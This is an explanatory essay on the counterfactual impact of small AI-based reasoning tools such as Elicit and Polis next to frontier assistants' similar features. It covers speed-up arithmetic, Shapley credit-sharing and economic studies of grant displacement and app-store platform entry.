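# What safety-motivated AI tools for reasoning add when frontier companies build similar products

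## The projects, the companies and the question

An epistemic tool is software that helps people find out what is true or reason better. Examples include a program that reads scientific papers and a website where a town's residents vote on one another's opinions. Many of these tools now run on large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Small organisations build many of them, some because they fear that AI is advancing faster than people can think about it. The companies that train the models have added similar features to their own products, which more than a billion people use. This raises the question of what the small organisations contribute that would not have existed without them.

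### Four examples

Elicit is a research assistant for people who read scientific literature. A user types a question, such as whether creatine improves memory, and the software searches a large index of academic papers, selects the relevant ones and builds a table with one row for each paper. The user chooses what to compare in the columns, such as the number of participants or the dose, and can go from an entry to the passage it came from.

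The company FutureSearch makes forecasting software. The software takes a question about the future that will have a definite answer, such as whether a central bank will cut its interest rate by March, looks for evidence, and returns a probability with reasons. Anyone can score a forecast once the outcome is known, which is an advantage that most work of this sort lacks.

Full Fact, a British charity, checks public claims and builds software for other fact-checkers. The software scans news and transcripts for checkable claims and matches them against claims that people have already checked, but human staff still write the verdicts.

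Polis is a tool for deliberation in large groups. Participants submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on the statements of others. They cannot reply to one another, so they cannot start quarrels. The software groups people who vote alike and displays the statements that win support across the groups. Taiwanese civic organisers used it in 2015 during the national debate over how to regulate Uber. The original design analyses votes statistically and does not need a language model.

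### Who builds them, and why

Full Fact was founded to address misleading political claims and Polis to support public participation, both well before ChatGPT. Other projects exist at least partly because of worry about AI itself. Elicit grew out of a nonprofit laboratory that studied how machine learning could support good reasoning, and is now a public benefit company, a for-profit firm whose charter also commits it to a public purpose. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, paid FutureSearch to develop tests of forecasting ability, as Lukas Finnveden mentions in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024). Forethought is a research nonprofit that studies how the world might handle the arrival of very capable AI, and much of the reasoning behind this kind of work is on its website.

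Finnveden expects AI eventually to take over most of society's work of finding things out, including research, forecasting and much of the explaining. Finnveden attributes most of the danger that AI systems will seize power from people to "unforced errors", because hardly anyone powerful wants that outcome but many underestimate how likely it is. Finnveden's own probability of such a takeover would more than halve if people were going to hold reasonable beliefs about the risk. The essay also argues that an early push might have lasting effects. People who start with poor tools have trouble recognising better ones, so a bad start can reinforce itself. People may also support a new method of inquiry while they still expect it to confirm what they believe, and oppose it once they learn that it contradicts them.

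Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt put more weight on timing in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025). They count forecasting tools, fact-checking systems and AI for philosophy among the applications that could help to avoid catastrophes that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. They concede that the market will supply most valuable applications soon after these become feasible, and they find it hard to imagine anyone bringing an important one forward by decades. They think an obviously profitable or fashionable application could be sped up by a few weeks or months, and one that has weaker commercial incentives or is hard to picture in advance by many months or even years. They argue that even a few months could matter because AI capabilities change so quickly, and could decide whether a protective capability arrives before the dangerous one it should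 counter. They suggest that perhaps 30% of the people who work on existential risk should focus on speeding up such applications.

Both essays rely on judgement. Neither documents a case in which an early tool improved an important decision, and the halved probability is one person's estimate. Even if better forecasts would prevent disasters, OpenAI or Google might supply them without help from small projects. Finnveden addressed this problem in 2024, advising builders to "avoid building stuff that others will build better" for two reasons. The first is the "bitter lesson", AI researchers' term for the repeated experience that methods which use more computation overtake methods which encode human expertise. The second is that large companies already have strong incentives to pursue some of the improvements that epistemic tools need most, such as AI agents that can stay on a task for longer.

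### What the large companies offer

Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general AI models. The usual examples are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose general-purpose assistants are ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, respectively. These assistants answer questions, write, program and search the web.

The frontier companies' products are most similar to those of the small projects in research. ChatGPT has a feature for long investigations, described in OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*. The user states what the report should achieve, and ChatGPT proposes a research plan that the user can edit. It then searches public web pages, uploaded files and connected apps, and the user can interrupt it or limit it to chosen websites. It produces a structured report with citations, a list of sources and a history of the steps it took. OpenAI's guide *Research with ChatGPT* (April 2026)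 gives a running time of 5 to 30 minutes. Gemini also has a Deep Research mode, which starts by making a plan and can use material from the user's Google Docs and Sheets, according to Coursera's *What Is ChatGPT Deep Research?*. Claude has a similar research mode.

For quicker questions, ChatGPT runs an ordinary web search and gives a short answer with links, typically within seconds. OpenAI advises users to review the linked sources before making decisions and cautions that search will not replace specialised databases such as subscription research tools. This caution applies less to deep research, which can now use authenticated industry data services if the user's plan and permissions allow it.

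People check facts by pasting a claim into an assistant and asking whether it is true; there is no dedicated fact-checking button. On the social network X, they tag Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, beneath a post and receive a public reply. Adam Fry, who leads ChatGPT's consumer product, said in an interview that ChatGPT searches the web for questions on health and finance because users want those answers to be current and factual (Schwartz, 2026, *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*).

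AI assistants can also forecast. Anyone can ask one for the probability that a bill will pass by June, and a model that reads the news before it answers already does a good part of what a specialised forecaster does. Forethought would like something more dependable. Its *Design sketches* (2026) proposes "ambient superforecasting", in which a person types a question about the future as if into Google and gets back a probability as good as a superforecaster's. Superforecasters are the rare people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

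The overlap is smallest in deliberation. An assistant can summarise a thousand comments that a town council pastes into it, but somebody still has to recruit residents, collect their votes and persuade them that the count is honest.

The frontier companies' products reach far more people than the small tools do. In early November 2026, Fry put ChatGPT at 1.2 billion weekly users, 200 million more than two months before. Google's parent company, Alphabet, said in October that the Gemini app had passed one billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). The two figures are not directly comparable, since a monthly count includes people who open an app once and don't return. A small tool with a million weekly users would be a great success by the field's standards, but its audience would be less than a tenth of one percent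 of ChatGPT's.

Only part of that audience is trying to find something out. OpenAI's economists and the Harvard economist David Deming analysed 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations and found that 24% were information-seeking in July 2025, up from 14% a year earlier, Tech Digest reported. Fry now puts the number of search-like queries in ChatGPT at about a fifth of Google's. That fraction is a rough guide at best, because OpenAI has not explained how it compared the two, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. Not every user gets the strongest version, either. OpenAI limits deep research by subscription plan, and on October 9, 2026 Google withdrew two of its three Gemini models from free accounts, leaving only Flash-Lite. A headline count of a billion users therefore overstates how many people have a first-rate research assistant, though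 even a small fraction of a billion is many people.

### How a small team builds a tool

Hardly any small project trains its own large model, because doing so costs far too much. Most teams pay to use a company's model through an API (application programming interface). The team's program sends text to the model on the company's servers, the model returns text, and the company charges by the token, a unit about as long as a short word. Epistemic tools are a very small part of this business. Rijo reports that Google's own model APIs handled nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2026, up from 7 billion a year earlier.

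The team writes scaffolding, which is the code, prompts, search steps and aggregation that surround a model without changing it. For example, a tool that answers medical questions from clinical trials might first ask the model to turn the user's question into several search queries, then run these against a database of papers. It sends each abstract back to the model with an instruction to judge whether the trial is relevant. It then sends the full text of the relevant trials with an instruction to extract the number of patients and the main result. It may send the same request three times and keep the majority answer, which removes some careless errors. Ordinary code then assembles a table of the results. A forecasting tool can work in much the same way, using news articles instead of trials and averaging several probability estimates at the end.

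The team also needs data and an interface. The data may be a licensed collection of documents, or a set of questions with known answers for testing each change. The interface matters because a doctor who cannot trace a number in the table to the sentence in the trial report has little reason to trust the number.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think outsiders can gain time on each of these ingredients. A team that has its dataset and interface ready can launch an application as soon as a new model makes it feasible, while others are only starting. Forethought's 2025 essay accepts that the next generation of models may erase the gains from scaffolding, but argues that the work is still worthwhile when the gains come during a critical period or help produce better data for later. Finnveden goes further in Forethought's 2024 essay and doubts that future forecasting systems will follow hard-coded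 steps at all, since a model that decides for itself when to look up how often similar events have happened doesn't need a program to tell it to.

Some teams use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, instead of an API. This protects a team from a supplier raising prices or retiring a model, and it keeps confidential documents in-house. But the team has to provide the hardware, and the model is usually some months behind the best.

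A team that rents its model from a frontier company competes with its own supplier. When the supplier improves the model, both the team's tool and the supplier's assistant improve. The supplier can also add search steps, citations and tables to its assistant whenever it sees demand for them.

### Three possible answers

A project's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. This can differ greatly from the project's visible success. Suppose a small team releases a tool in 2026 that checks whether a cited paper supports the sentence that cites it, and researchers like it.

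The tool may be a speed-up, bringing forward something that would have come later anyway. If the general-purpose assistants would have done the same check equally well by 2028, the team has given its users two years of earlier access. The value of those years depends on how many people use the tool in that time and what they do differently because of it.

The project may instead be substitution, where the team does what someone else was about to do. Another start-up might have been a month from releasing the same product, or the next version of ChatGPT might already have performed the check unprompted. Users then end up roughly where they would have been without the tool, however good it is, and the team's money and talent might have done more elsewhere.

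The project might also change what companies build. An assistant's developers might copy the way the tool displays the supporting sentence next to the claim, or adopt the team's test questions as a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models. Either change would then reach people who have never heard of the tool. The team might also keep serving a group that no large company finds worth the effort, such as the committees that write hospital guidelines.

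A launch date, a user count and a good review are consistent with any of these answers, because they don't show what would have happened without the tool. The answer can also differ between users. The same citation checker could give a guideline committee two years of use that it would not otherwise have had, while giving a student only what ChatGPT would have done that afternoon.

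## How counterfactual impact is calculated

Every estimate of counterfactual impact is partly a guess, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the team had not built its tool. But the arithmetic is simple enough that readers can see which guesses matter most.

### The area between two curves

Imagine a graph with time along the bottom and useful use up the side. Useful use is the number of people who get a certain kind of help in a given month, multiplied by how much good it does each of them. One curve traces useful use with the project and the other traces it without. The project's impact is the area between the curves:

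Impact = ∫₀ᵀ [ W(t) − B(t) ] dt

Here t is time in months, starting from 0 in the month the team begins work. The calculation stops at month T, when the curves have merged or nobody can sensibly guess any further. W(t) is useful use in month t with the project, and B(t), the baseline, is useful use in that month without it. The integral (∫ and dt) adds up the gap between the curves from month 0 to month T. The total is in user-months, where one user-month is one person benefiting for one month.

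Both curves count everyone who gets the help, whoever supplies it, so a researcher who moves from ChatGPT to the small tool and gets equally good answers adds nothing to the area between the curves. That area can be negative, for instance if the project drew people away from something better.

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, uses the same construction on a far larger scale. Ord plots the value of humanity at each moment and takes the worth of any change to be the area between the old trajectory and the altered one. In the simplest case the whole curve moves to the left by a short time δ. Ord calls this an "advancement" and keeps "speed-up" for a permanent quickening of progress, but a speed-up in the sense of an earlier arrival is Ord's advancement. Sliding a curve to the left cuts a thin strip off its beginning and adds one at its end, so that

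Gain ≈ (height at the end − height at the start) × δ

and the shape in between drops out. Use of a new kind of tool starts at zero and eventually levels off. Bringing that tool forward by δ months is therefore worth the final level of use times δ, whether the climb to that level takes three months or three years.

The formula holds only if the end date stays the same. If the end date moves earlier along with everything else, the same benefits arrive sooner but do not increase. This is true of some epistemic work. For example, a hospital committee writing one guideline on stroke needs only one literature review, even if a tool lets it finish in March rather than September. The gain is six months of better treatment for patients, which a count of user-months does not measure.

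Ord also points out that people tend to compare an innovation with a world in which it never happens. If it was bound to happen, whoever did it first only made it happen sooner. Farming began independently in at least five parts of the world, so its first inventors only brought it forward. The phonetic alphabet appeared only once, so its inventors may have made a more lasting difference. Most epistemic tools look more like farming, because several companies have the models, the documents and a reason to build such tools.

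The baseline therefore includes any progress that would happen without the project. In *The Green Book 2026* (2026), its manual for judging spending proposals, the British Treasury calls the baseline "business as usual" and says this does not mean doing nothing. Officials have to consider what people and organisations would do to reach their own aims without the new spending. The Treasury calls outcomes that would have happened anyway "deadweight" and those the proposal causes "additionality". It warns that overstating the costs and risks of business as usual makes a proposal look better than it is. For an epistemic tool, the baseline includes the next few releases of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

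### Five quantities

Drawing whole curves is hard, so it helps to break the area into quantities that a team can estimate one at a time:

Impact = ∫ₐᵇ N(t) × (1 − s) × q(t) dt

- a is the month in which the tool arrives, and b the month in which general-purpose assistants match it.
- q(t) is the size of the tool's lead in quality in month t, on a scale where 1 is its full advantage at the start. The rate at which the lead decays is the rate at which q(t) falls.
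- N(t) is the number of users in month t.
- s is the share of those users who would otherwise have had something as good.

The team has some control over a but almost none over b, which depends on the frontier developers' release schedules. Estimating q is easiest where answers can be checked independently. In forecasting, for example, researchers can score a tool and a plain model on the same questions. The share s is usually the hardest to estimate, because it depends on what people would have found if they had looked for alternatives, which satisfied users rarely do.

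The numbers in this example are invented. A small team releases a literature tool nine months before assistants match it, and the tool has 2,000 users throughout. Of these, 40% had an equal alternative all along, perhaps a rival's product that they had not tried. The other 1,200 had no equal alternative for those nine months, which gives 10,800 user-months (1,200 × 9).

This calculation flatters the tool, because it assumes a full lead and a full user base for the whole nine months. More realistic assumptions reduce the total quickly:

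| Assumption (all numbers invented) | User-months |
|---|---|
| Full lead and 2,000 users for all nine months | 10,800 |
| The same, but the tool launches three months late | 7,200 |
| The lead shrinks steadily to zero over the nine months | 5,400 |
| Users grow steadily from zero to 2,000, with a full lead | 5,400 |
| Users grow steadily while the lead shrinks steadily | 1,800 |

In the last row, the total is only a sixth of the original. The tool's lead is largest when few people have heard of it, and by the time more people have, the assistants have almost caught up. Delay also removes a larger share of the total when the lead is shrinking. A tool that launches three months late misses the months when its lead would have been largest, so its total falls from 5,400 user-months to 2,400. That is a loss of 56%, compared with 33% for the same delay when the tool keeps its full lead.

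### The small tool against the large platform

Suppose instead that the team tries to get its feature into a platform with 100 million users and has a 1% chance of bringing the feature forward by a quarter of a month. The expected gain is 100 million × 0.25 × 0.01, or 250,000 user-months, about 23 times the small tool's 10,800. This is an average over many such attempts. Out of every 100, about 99 would achieve nothing and 1 would gain 25 million user-months.

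That advantage disappears if the chance of influencing the platform is about 1 in 2,300, and no team can tell beforehand whether its chance is 1 in 100 or 1 in 2,300. Not all 100 million people will use the feature, either. If one in twenty does, the expected gain falls to 12,500 user-months, only slightly more than the small tool's.

The comparison also treats all user-months as equally valuable. If each user of the small tool gains 50 times as much per month as a platform user, the small tool is worth 540,000 of the platform's user-months, more than twice the value of the platform route. The two routes are equally valuable at a factor of about 23. A factor of 50 is plausible when the users differ enough. For example, a student who checks one citation a month might save five minutes, while a reviewer who screens a thousand abstracts might save four hours. But the team has to show the difference,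 because builders are inclined to believe that their own users matter more.

A project can have both effects. If the platform's designers got the idea from the small tool, the two amounts add up. The copy shortens the tool's lead and may put the team out of business, which a founder will feel as a failure, even though people as a whole get the benefit sooner. A funder also has to consider what the team would have done otherwise. If its engineers would have built another tool worth 4,000 user-months, choosing this one gains 6,800 user-months.

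User-months suit benefits that build up gradually. They are less suited to Forethought's main hope, that a protective capability arrives before the danger it should counter, because a speed-up then matters only if it makes the capability arrive first. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a danger is equally likely to appear in any of the next 24 months and that the tool would arrive sometime in that period. Bringing the tool forward by one month raises the chance that it comes first by 1 in 24, or about 4 percentage points. If the danger is grave enough, that increase is very valuable, however few users the tool has. Anyone who makes this argument still has to name the danger and explain how the tool would avert it once people had it.

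### Why speed-ups shrink

The nine-month lead was an assumption, and Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) contain four reasons to expect less.

Markets fill many of the best openings, because investors and founders are also looking for useful applications and have probably thought of whatever a philanthropist finds obvious. For these tools, s in the formula is high from the day of launch. Forethought suggests picking applications that the market rewards poorly, but the market often neglects a tool because few people would pay for it. The lead may then last longer, but N may be small, so the project has to rely on each user gaining a lot.

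Markets also compensate for outside investment. A start-up that was planning a citation checker may see a free one, funded by a foundation, and build something else. In that case the foundation's money has replaced private work, and use of citation checkers gradually returns to where it would have been unless the foundation keeps paying. Economists have looked for the same displacement in government research grants. Forethought replies that the market may take a year or two to adjust, and that the project does good in the meantime. This is reasonable, but the start-up's engineers may move to other work within weeks, and how quickly rivals react is an empirical question.

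Once AI can write most of a tool, a later rival may need only a few days to copy what took a small team a year, so q falls quickly. Finnveden, writing for Forethought, also expects frontier companies to have a big advantage in speeding up epistemic tools, because they have the newest models and algorithms. Forethought suggests choosing work that will be automated late, such as work that needs human participants or experiments limited by the speed of biological processes. It also suggests that a project demonstrating a tool's value may draw companies in. Such a project does more good the faster others copy it.

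The last reason is that the technical foundations change. Deep learning made the older generation of automatic translation tools obsolete, and a program that works around the weaknesses of this year's models may be useless with next year's. In that case, q drops to zero on the day the new model is released instead of declining gradually. Forethought advises aiming at the near future, which is easier to predict, and choosing durable goods such as curated datasets over scaffolding written for a particular model.

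All four replies are arguments about where to look, and none includes a case where someone measured the acceleration. Without such measurements, Forethought's guess at the possible acceleration ranges from a few weeks to years. For the 1,200 people in the example, two weeks would add 600 user-months and two years would add 28,800. With a range that wide, picking the right application matters more than building it a little better or faster. Forethought thinks some acceleration is possible because money and talent are still pouring into AI, which would not happen if people had already taken the good opportunities.

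Forethought's later piece, *AI for AI for Epistemics*, argues with fair confidence that developers could build several very useful epistemic applications with existing models and simply haven't done so. But it also expects AI to take over more of the development work, so that anyone with a large computing budget could build strong tools quickly. Computing power, users' trust and ground truth would then be scarce. If so, a project that only writes good software is contributing the part that will soon be easiest to produce.

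Trust complicates the calculation, because people may stay with the tool they learned to rely on even after better ones appear. Forethought calls the harmful version "trust lock-in". A mediocre early tool may keep users who would otherwise have moved to something better. In that case q is below zero, and the project does harm for as long as the tool stays popular, even though its usage figures would look good. Forethought doubts that building early makes this problem more likely, since some tool will come first anyway. If the baseline is a worse tool winning people's trust, an early and honest one has an impact that lasts well beyond its technical lead.

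### Credit when two parties are both necessary

Suppose the 1% chance happens. The platform adds the feature a week early, and its users gain 25 million user-months. This gain required both the nonprofit's design, which prompted the platform to act, and the platform's access to those users.

The forecaster Nuño Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, defines the simple counterfactual as the value of the world minus the value of the world without the agent. By that rule, the nonprofit gets credit for all 25 million user-months, since none would have happened without it. The platform gets the same credit for the same reason, so together they can claim 50 million, twice what happened. The rule can also give too little credit. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus independently at roughly the same time, so removing either one changes nothing, and each gets zero credit.

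The Shapley value avoids both results. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953, and it became a central idea in cooperative game theory, the mathematics of what people can achieve together and how they might share it (Hart 2008, *Shapley Value*). A party's Shapley value is the average amount it adds at the moment of joining, taken over every order in which the parties could have joined. Here, whether the nonprofit or the platform joins first, the first adds nothing and the second adds 25 million. Each party therefore averages 12.5 million, and the shares sum to the true total of 25 million.

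Now suppose two nonprofits publish equally good designs, either of which would have been enough. The platform and the two designers can arrive in six possible orders. The platform adds everything in the four where at least one designer arrives before it, and each designer adds everything in one. The platform therefore gets two thirds of the credit and each designer gets a sixth, whereas the simple counterfactual would give each designer nothing. Sempere reaches the same fractions for an employer and two equally qualified applicants for one job.

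If we split credit on the platform route, we also have to split it for the small tool, because the tool runs on a model rented from a frontier company. The team's share of the 10,800 user-months would be half (5,400) if only one company could supply the model, and three quarters (8,100) if three interchangeable companies could. A team that can switch models therefore deserves more of the credit for its tool than one that can't.

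The method's answer depends on how one counts the parties, a weakness that matters with large companies. Sempere imagines a charity whose reminders lead 500,000 more people in an Indian state to get vaccinated at clinics the government built. If the government counts as one party, the charity's share is 250,000 people. If one counts it as ten bodies, all of them necessary, the charity's share falls to about 45,000, even though only the counting has changed. A platform could likewise count as one party or as a dozen departments, and no fact about the feature determines which count is right.

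People also disagree about whether to use such shares to choose what to do. Sempere thinks they should, and gives an example of two donors with $1,000 each. They can jointly fund one project that yields 15 units of good, or each fund a separate project that yields 10. Each donor can claim a counterfactual impact of 15 for the joint project, so if both maximize counterfactual impact, they produce 15 units in total instead of 20. The Shapley value would credit each donor with 7.5 for the joint project and 10 for a separate one, so both would choose the separate projects.

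In *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) argued against judging an act by its agent's share of the total. In one of his cases, as retold by Philosophy Now, four people can save a hundred lives, but only if all of them join the rescue, and one of them could instead save fifty people alone. Dividing by four gives that person 25 lives for joining and 50 for leaving, so the person leaves and a hundred people die instead of fifty. A full Shapley calculation gives that person 62.5 lives for joining, which is more than the 50 for leaving, because it includes what the person could do alone, a counterfactual comparison that plain division leaves out.

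The difference a grant makes is the right number for a funder who is deciding on the grant and can take the platform's behaviour more or less as given. Shapley shares are useful when the parties plan together, or when someone is handing out rewards afterwards. *The Green Book 2026*, published by the Treasury, describes splitting the value among a group of projects as not meaningful when they bring about a radical and lasting change together. Adding up the simple counterfactual claims of a nonprofit, its funder and the platform would wrongly treat each as having produced a separate benefit.

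### Stand-ins for the world without the project

A medical trial uses a control group to estimate what would have happened without the treatment. Control groups work less well for software on the open web. A team could withhold its tool from half of the people who sign up and compare the two halves to learn something about the direct effect on users. But rivals can see the tool too, and may copy it or give up on building their own because of it. Those reactions affect both halves equally, so the comparison would miss them.

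Researchers have found other stand-ins, several of which appear in an American antitrust case. The Federal Trade Commission accused Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, of monopolization, and the court had to decide what people would use if they could not use Meta's apps. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal District Court Rejects the FTC's Monopolization Case Against Meta Platforms* (2025) lists the evidence. An expert witness for Meta paid people to cut down on Facebook or Instagram. When both apps went down in October 2021, use of TikTok and YouTube rose more than use of other apps. Another expert for Meta compared what happened after India banned TikTok in 2020 with a "synthetic control", a blend of other data built to represent India without the ban.

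According to PPC Land's *Federal court dismisses FTC antitrust case against Meta*, the paid experiment gave 6,000 participants $4 for each hour they cut from their use. Those who cut their time on Facebook spent the largest share of it on YouTube, followed by Instagram and TikTok. After the Indian ban, time on Facebook rose by more than 60% and use of Instagram roughly doubled compared with the synthetic control. Meta paid for some of this work, but the outages and the ban gave similar evidence, and the judge accepted that people treat these apps as substitutes.

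A small team could do the same at modest cost by paying two hundred users to go without its tool for a month, tracking what they use instead, and comparing the quality of their work. The Meta experiments tracked where people's time went, which was the question in court, but here the quality comparison is essential because a researcher may turn to ChatGPT and get a worse answer, or the same answer in half the time. This test would give a fair estimate of s and some idea of q. To estimate b, the month in which assistants caught up, the team can give the same tasks to each new assistant release and note when one first matches its tool.

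Short interruptions are still limited as evidence. During a 90-minute outage people use whatever is available, but over a year they might find a better alternative or somebody might build one. A month without the tool also compares it only with today's alternatives, which the tool may have helped to shape. If ChatGPT displays sources the way it does because its designers admired a small project, users who go back to ChatGPT will report that they hardly miss the project, and the experiment will put its impact near zero even though its influence was large. That kind of influence is better measured with historical evidence, such as which product had the feature first, who moved from one team to the other, and what the platform's designers say about where they got the idea.

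## Evidence on displacement from grants and from platform entry

Economists have measured displacement in two settings that resemble the market for epistemic tools. The first is government grants to laboratories and small firms, which may lead to more research or may only fund work the recipients had already planned. The second is platform entry, in which the owners of platforms such as Android and Amazon launch their own versions of products that smaller firms already sell there.

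### Whether grants add work

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) paid for 28% of American medical research in 2008. Drug companies might have done some of that work themselves, so counting the discoveries it led to could overstate what the money achieved. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, used the agency's funding rules to get around this problem. Committees that each cover one scientific field score the applications. Institutes that each cover a disease then fund applications in order of their rank within the committee that scored them, until the money runs out. Close to the cutoff, success depends largely on luck, so some research areas get more funding than others by chance.

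The paper illustrates this with two fields of cancer research, each with five $2 million applications near the cutoff. The applications have the same average scores in both fields, and chance alone would fund half of them, or $5 million worth per field. One field gets three funded and the other gets two, so one receives $1 million more than expected and the other $1 million less. The difference in what companies later patent in the two fields is a fair measure of the money's effect.

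The study sorted 153,076 grants from 1980 to 2005 into 14,085 combinations of disease, field and year, and followed patents up to 2012. An extra $10 million in NIH funding for one of these areas led to 2.7 more private-sector patents, or about one for every two or three grants. Half of the patents resulting from NIH funding were for diseases other than the one the grant targeted.

To test for displacement, Azoulay and colleagues counted every private patent that drew on research similar to the NIH's, whether or not it cited NIH-funded work. If public money had only replaced company money, that total would not have changed. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval that just reaches zero. A broader comparison, which uses ordinary changes in funding as well as windfalls, gives a more precise estimate of 3.2 patents, but that estimate is more likely to reflect the NIH funding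 areas that companies were about to enter anyway. Some displacement could also go undetected if companies cut their own research in an area while scientists trained by the NIH made up the difference.

A small software team is more like a small firm than a university laboratory. Howell's *Financing Innovation* (2017) studied start-ups that applied for grants from the US Department of Energy. Officials run competitions on narrow topics, such as solar-powered desalination, and rank the ten or so applicants to each. A separate office decides how many will win, usually one or two, and the officials do not know that number when they rank the applicants. Howell compared the firms just above the cutoff with those just below it.

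An early draft, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (2014), reports that the department received applications from 7,436 firms between 1983 and 2013, and that its rankings survive from 1995. A first grant of $150,000 raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital from 10% to 19%, and its chance of earning any revenue from 52% to 63%. These increases are hard to reconcile with the idea that the department was funding projects investors would have financed anyway. The grants seem to have helped by paying for prototypes. Investors could see who had won, but an applicant's rank did not predict its later success, so winning was weak evidence of a firm's quality.

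Later grants had much smaller effects. Howell's (2019) *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy and Fossil Energy SBIR Programs*, a report for the department, found that a first grant increased a firm's employment by about 19%, while a second grant of up to $1 million had no detectable effect on employment or revenue. Each previous award reduced the next award's effect on a firm's citation-weighted patents by 20%.

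Other grants and subsidies do displace private money. Howell's NBER summary, *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, reports that grants appear to crowd out private investment among larger firms that win many of them. It also covers the tax credits that most American states offer to angel investors, individuals who put their own money into young companies. The credits increased the number of angel investments by about 18%, but Howell and colleagues found no increase in new high-tech firms or in jobs. Many investors had claimed the credit for deals they would have made regardless, so the number of investments was a misleading measure of the policy's success.

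Howell's venture capital result has a similar weakness, because it covers only the winners, not the whole field. A firm that raises money thanks to a grant may be taking it from a competitor. Howell found no sign that winners harmed the losing applicants, but did not estimate whether total investment in energy start-ups rose. Issues in Science and Technology's *Nurturing America's Seed Fund* cites evidence that the department's grants can stimulate related work at other firms, while Howell's 2014 draft found signs that little knowledge spilled over. A funder of epistemic tools would need a field-wide count like the one for NIH patents, because a growing team's new users may have left an equally good tool.

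Grants for epistemic tools probably displace more private funding than grants for energy hardware do. Howell found that grants had larger effects for young firms, for immature technologies such as solar and wind, and in years when venture capital was scarce. Many epistemic tool teams are young, but investors are enthusiastic about AI. A wave-power generator also takes years and a lot of capital to test, whereas a programmer with an AI assistant can build a prototype citation checker in a few weeks. The case for a grant is stronger when investors see no profit in the tool, and Forethought expects the market to be slowest to provide such tools.

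Even when the work would have happened anyway, the source of the money can determine who gets to use the results. Howell and colleagues found that when federal funding fell for researchers at 22 American universities, their chance of founding a high-tech start-up nearly halved, their chance of being an inventor on a patent doubled, and they published less. This was partly because they turned to private funders, which usually claim rights to the results. Similarly, a grant might ensure that a set of test questions is public when a company would have kept it private.

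### When the platform owner launches a rival

Developers call it "sherlocking" when Apple copies their product. The name comes from Apple's search program Sherlock, which took over the functions of an independent program named Watson. Amazon does something similar when it starts to sell goods that other sellers on its site have made popular. Zhu and Liu (2018), in *Competing with complementors*, found that Amazon tends to choose products that are already successful and avoid those that take a lot of effort to grow. After Amazon enters, the independent sellers do less to expand on the site, but demand for the products increases and shipping costs fall, which benefits customers.

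Wen and Zhu (2019), in *Threat of platform-owner entry and complementor responses*, studied Android developers who had reason to expect Google to enter their market. As the threat grew, the developers did less to improve the affected apps and charged more for them, as one might with a product that has a limited life, and they moved their efforts to other work. Wen and Zhu point out that this shift could be a loss if the other areas were less lucrative, or a gain if it stopped people from building redundant apps.

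Platform entry can also encourage innovation. *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?* (Foerderer, Kude and colleagues, 2018) followed 6,620 apps around the time Google launched Google Photos in 2015, and found that photography apps became 9.6% more likely to release a major update. Foerderer and colleagues concluded that the launch had drawn consumers' attention to photography apps in general, not that developers were racing to keep up with Google. The larger and more diversified developers benefited most, and most epistemic tool teams don't fit that description.

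*Sherlocking* (Leyden, 2026), the widest and most recent study, examines 23 occasions between 2016 and 2021 when Apple entered a market in its App Store. Apple released a separate app in 14 cases, such as Translate, and built the function into the iPhone's operating system in the other 9. Leyden used a language model to find apps whose descriptions resembled Apple's offering, which gave 2,034 iPhone apps and 884 Android apps for comparison (apps are counted once for each market they belong to). Google did not enter the same markets at the same times, so the Android apps indicate what would have happened without Apple's entry. The study compares the nine months before each entry with the nine months after.

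The number of new apps hardly changed, although the estimate is too rough to rule out a rise or fall of about a quarter. The number of apps leaving the store did not increase either, but that is weak evidence that the remaining apps were doing well, since a developer can abandon an app and leave it in the store at almost no cost. The clearest change was in app prices.

| Change in rival iPhone apps, relative to Android | All 23 entries | Separate Apple app | Built into the iPhone |
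|---|---|---|---|
| Average price | +$0.70 | +$0.15 | +$1.17 |
| Share of apps that are free | −9.7 points | −1.6 points | −16.5 points |

Almost all of the increase came from free apps that began to charge, because apps that already charged barely raised their prices. These figures include only apps that stayed in the store for all 18 months. They are also averages, and in many of the 23 markets Leyden found no detectable effect on price or quality.

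### Why the findings differ

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Sellers' effort, customers' demand and the price of an app can move in different directions after the same event, as they did on Amazon. Timing also matters. Wen and Zhu studied developers who expected Google to enter their market, and Foerderer and colleagues studied developers after Google had entered. The threat of entry gives small firms a reason to stop investing but brings them no new customers, while a launch brings publicity that may also attract customers to them.

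Amazon goes after successful products, but Leyden cites Halckenhaeusser and colleagues (2025), who found that Apple tends to enter categories with dissatisfied users, little innovation and a few dominant apps. A new rival may do some good in a stagnant category, but in a thriving one it takes customers from firms that were serving them well.

The effects of platform entry vary within companies as well as between them. Jamison, Tęcza and Wang (2023), in *Effects of platforms' entry into own marketplace*, found that Apple's launches encouraged other developers and Google's did not. But Google Photos is an exception, and Leyden's results for Apple vary greatly from market to market. Zhu, in *Friends or foes?*, a review of this research, also concludes that both the motives for entry and its effects vary. A builder who expects ChatGPT to copy a feature can't predict the effect from any one of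 these cases.

### What carries over to AI tools

The main similarity is that a frontier developer both supplies the model and sells a rival product. Features such as deep research are also more like functions built into the iPhone than separate apps, because they appear inside an assistant people already use. Built-in functions had the larger effects in Leyden's study. If small epistemic tools respond as the iPhone apps did, some that are now free will begin to charge. This would be most likely to hurt people who need something the assistant lacks and can't afford to pay for it.

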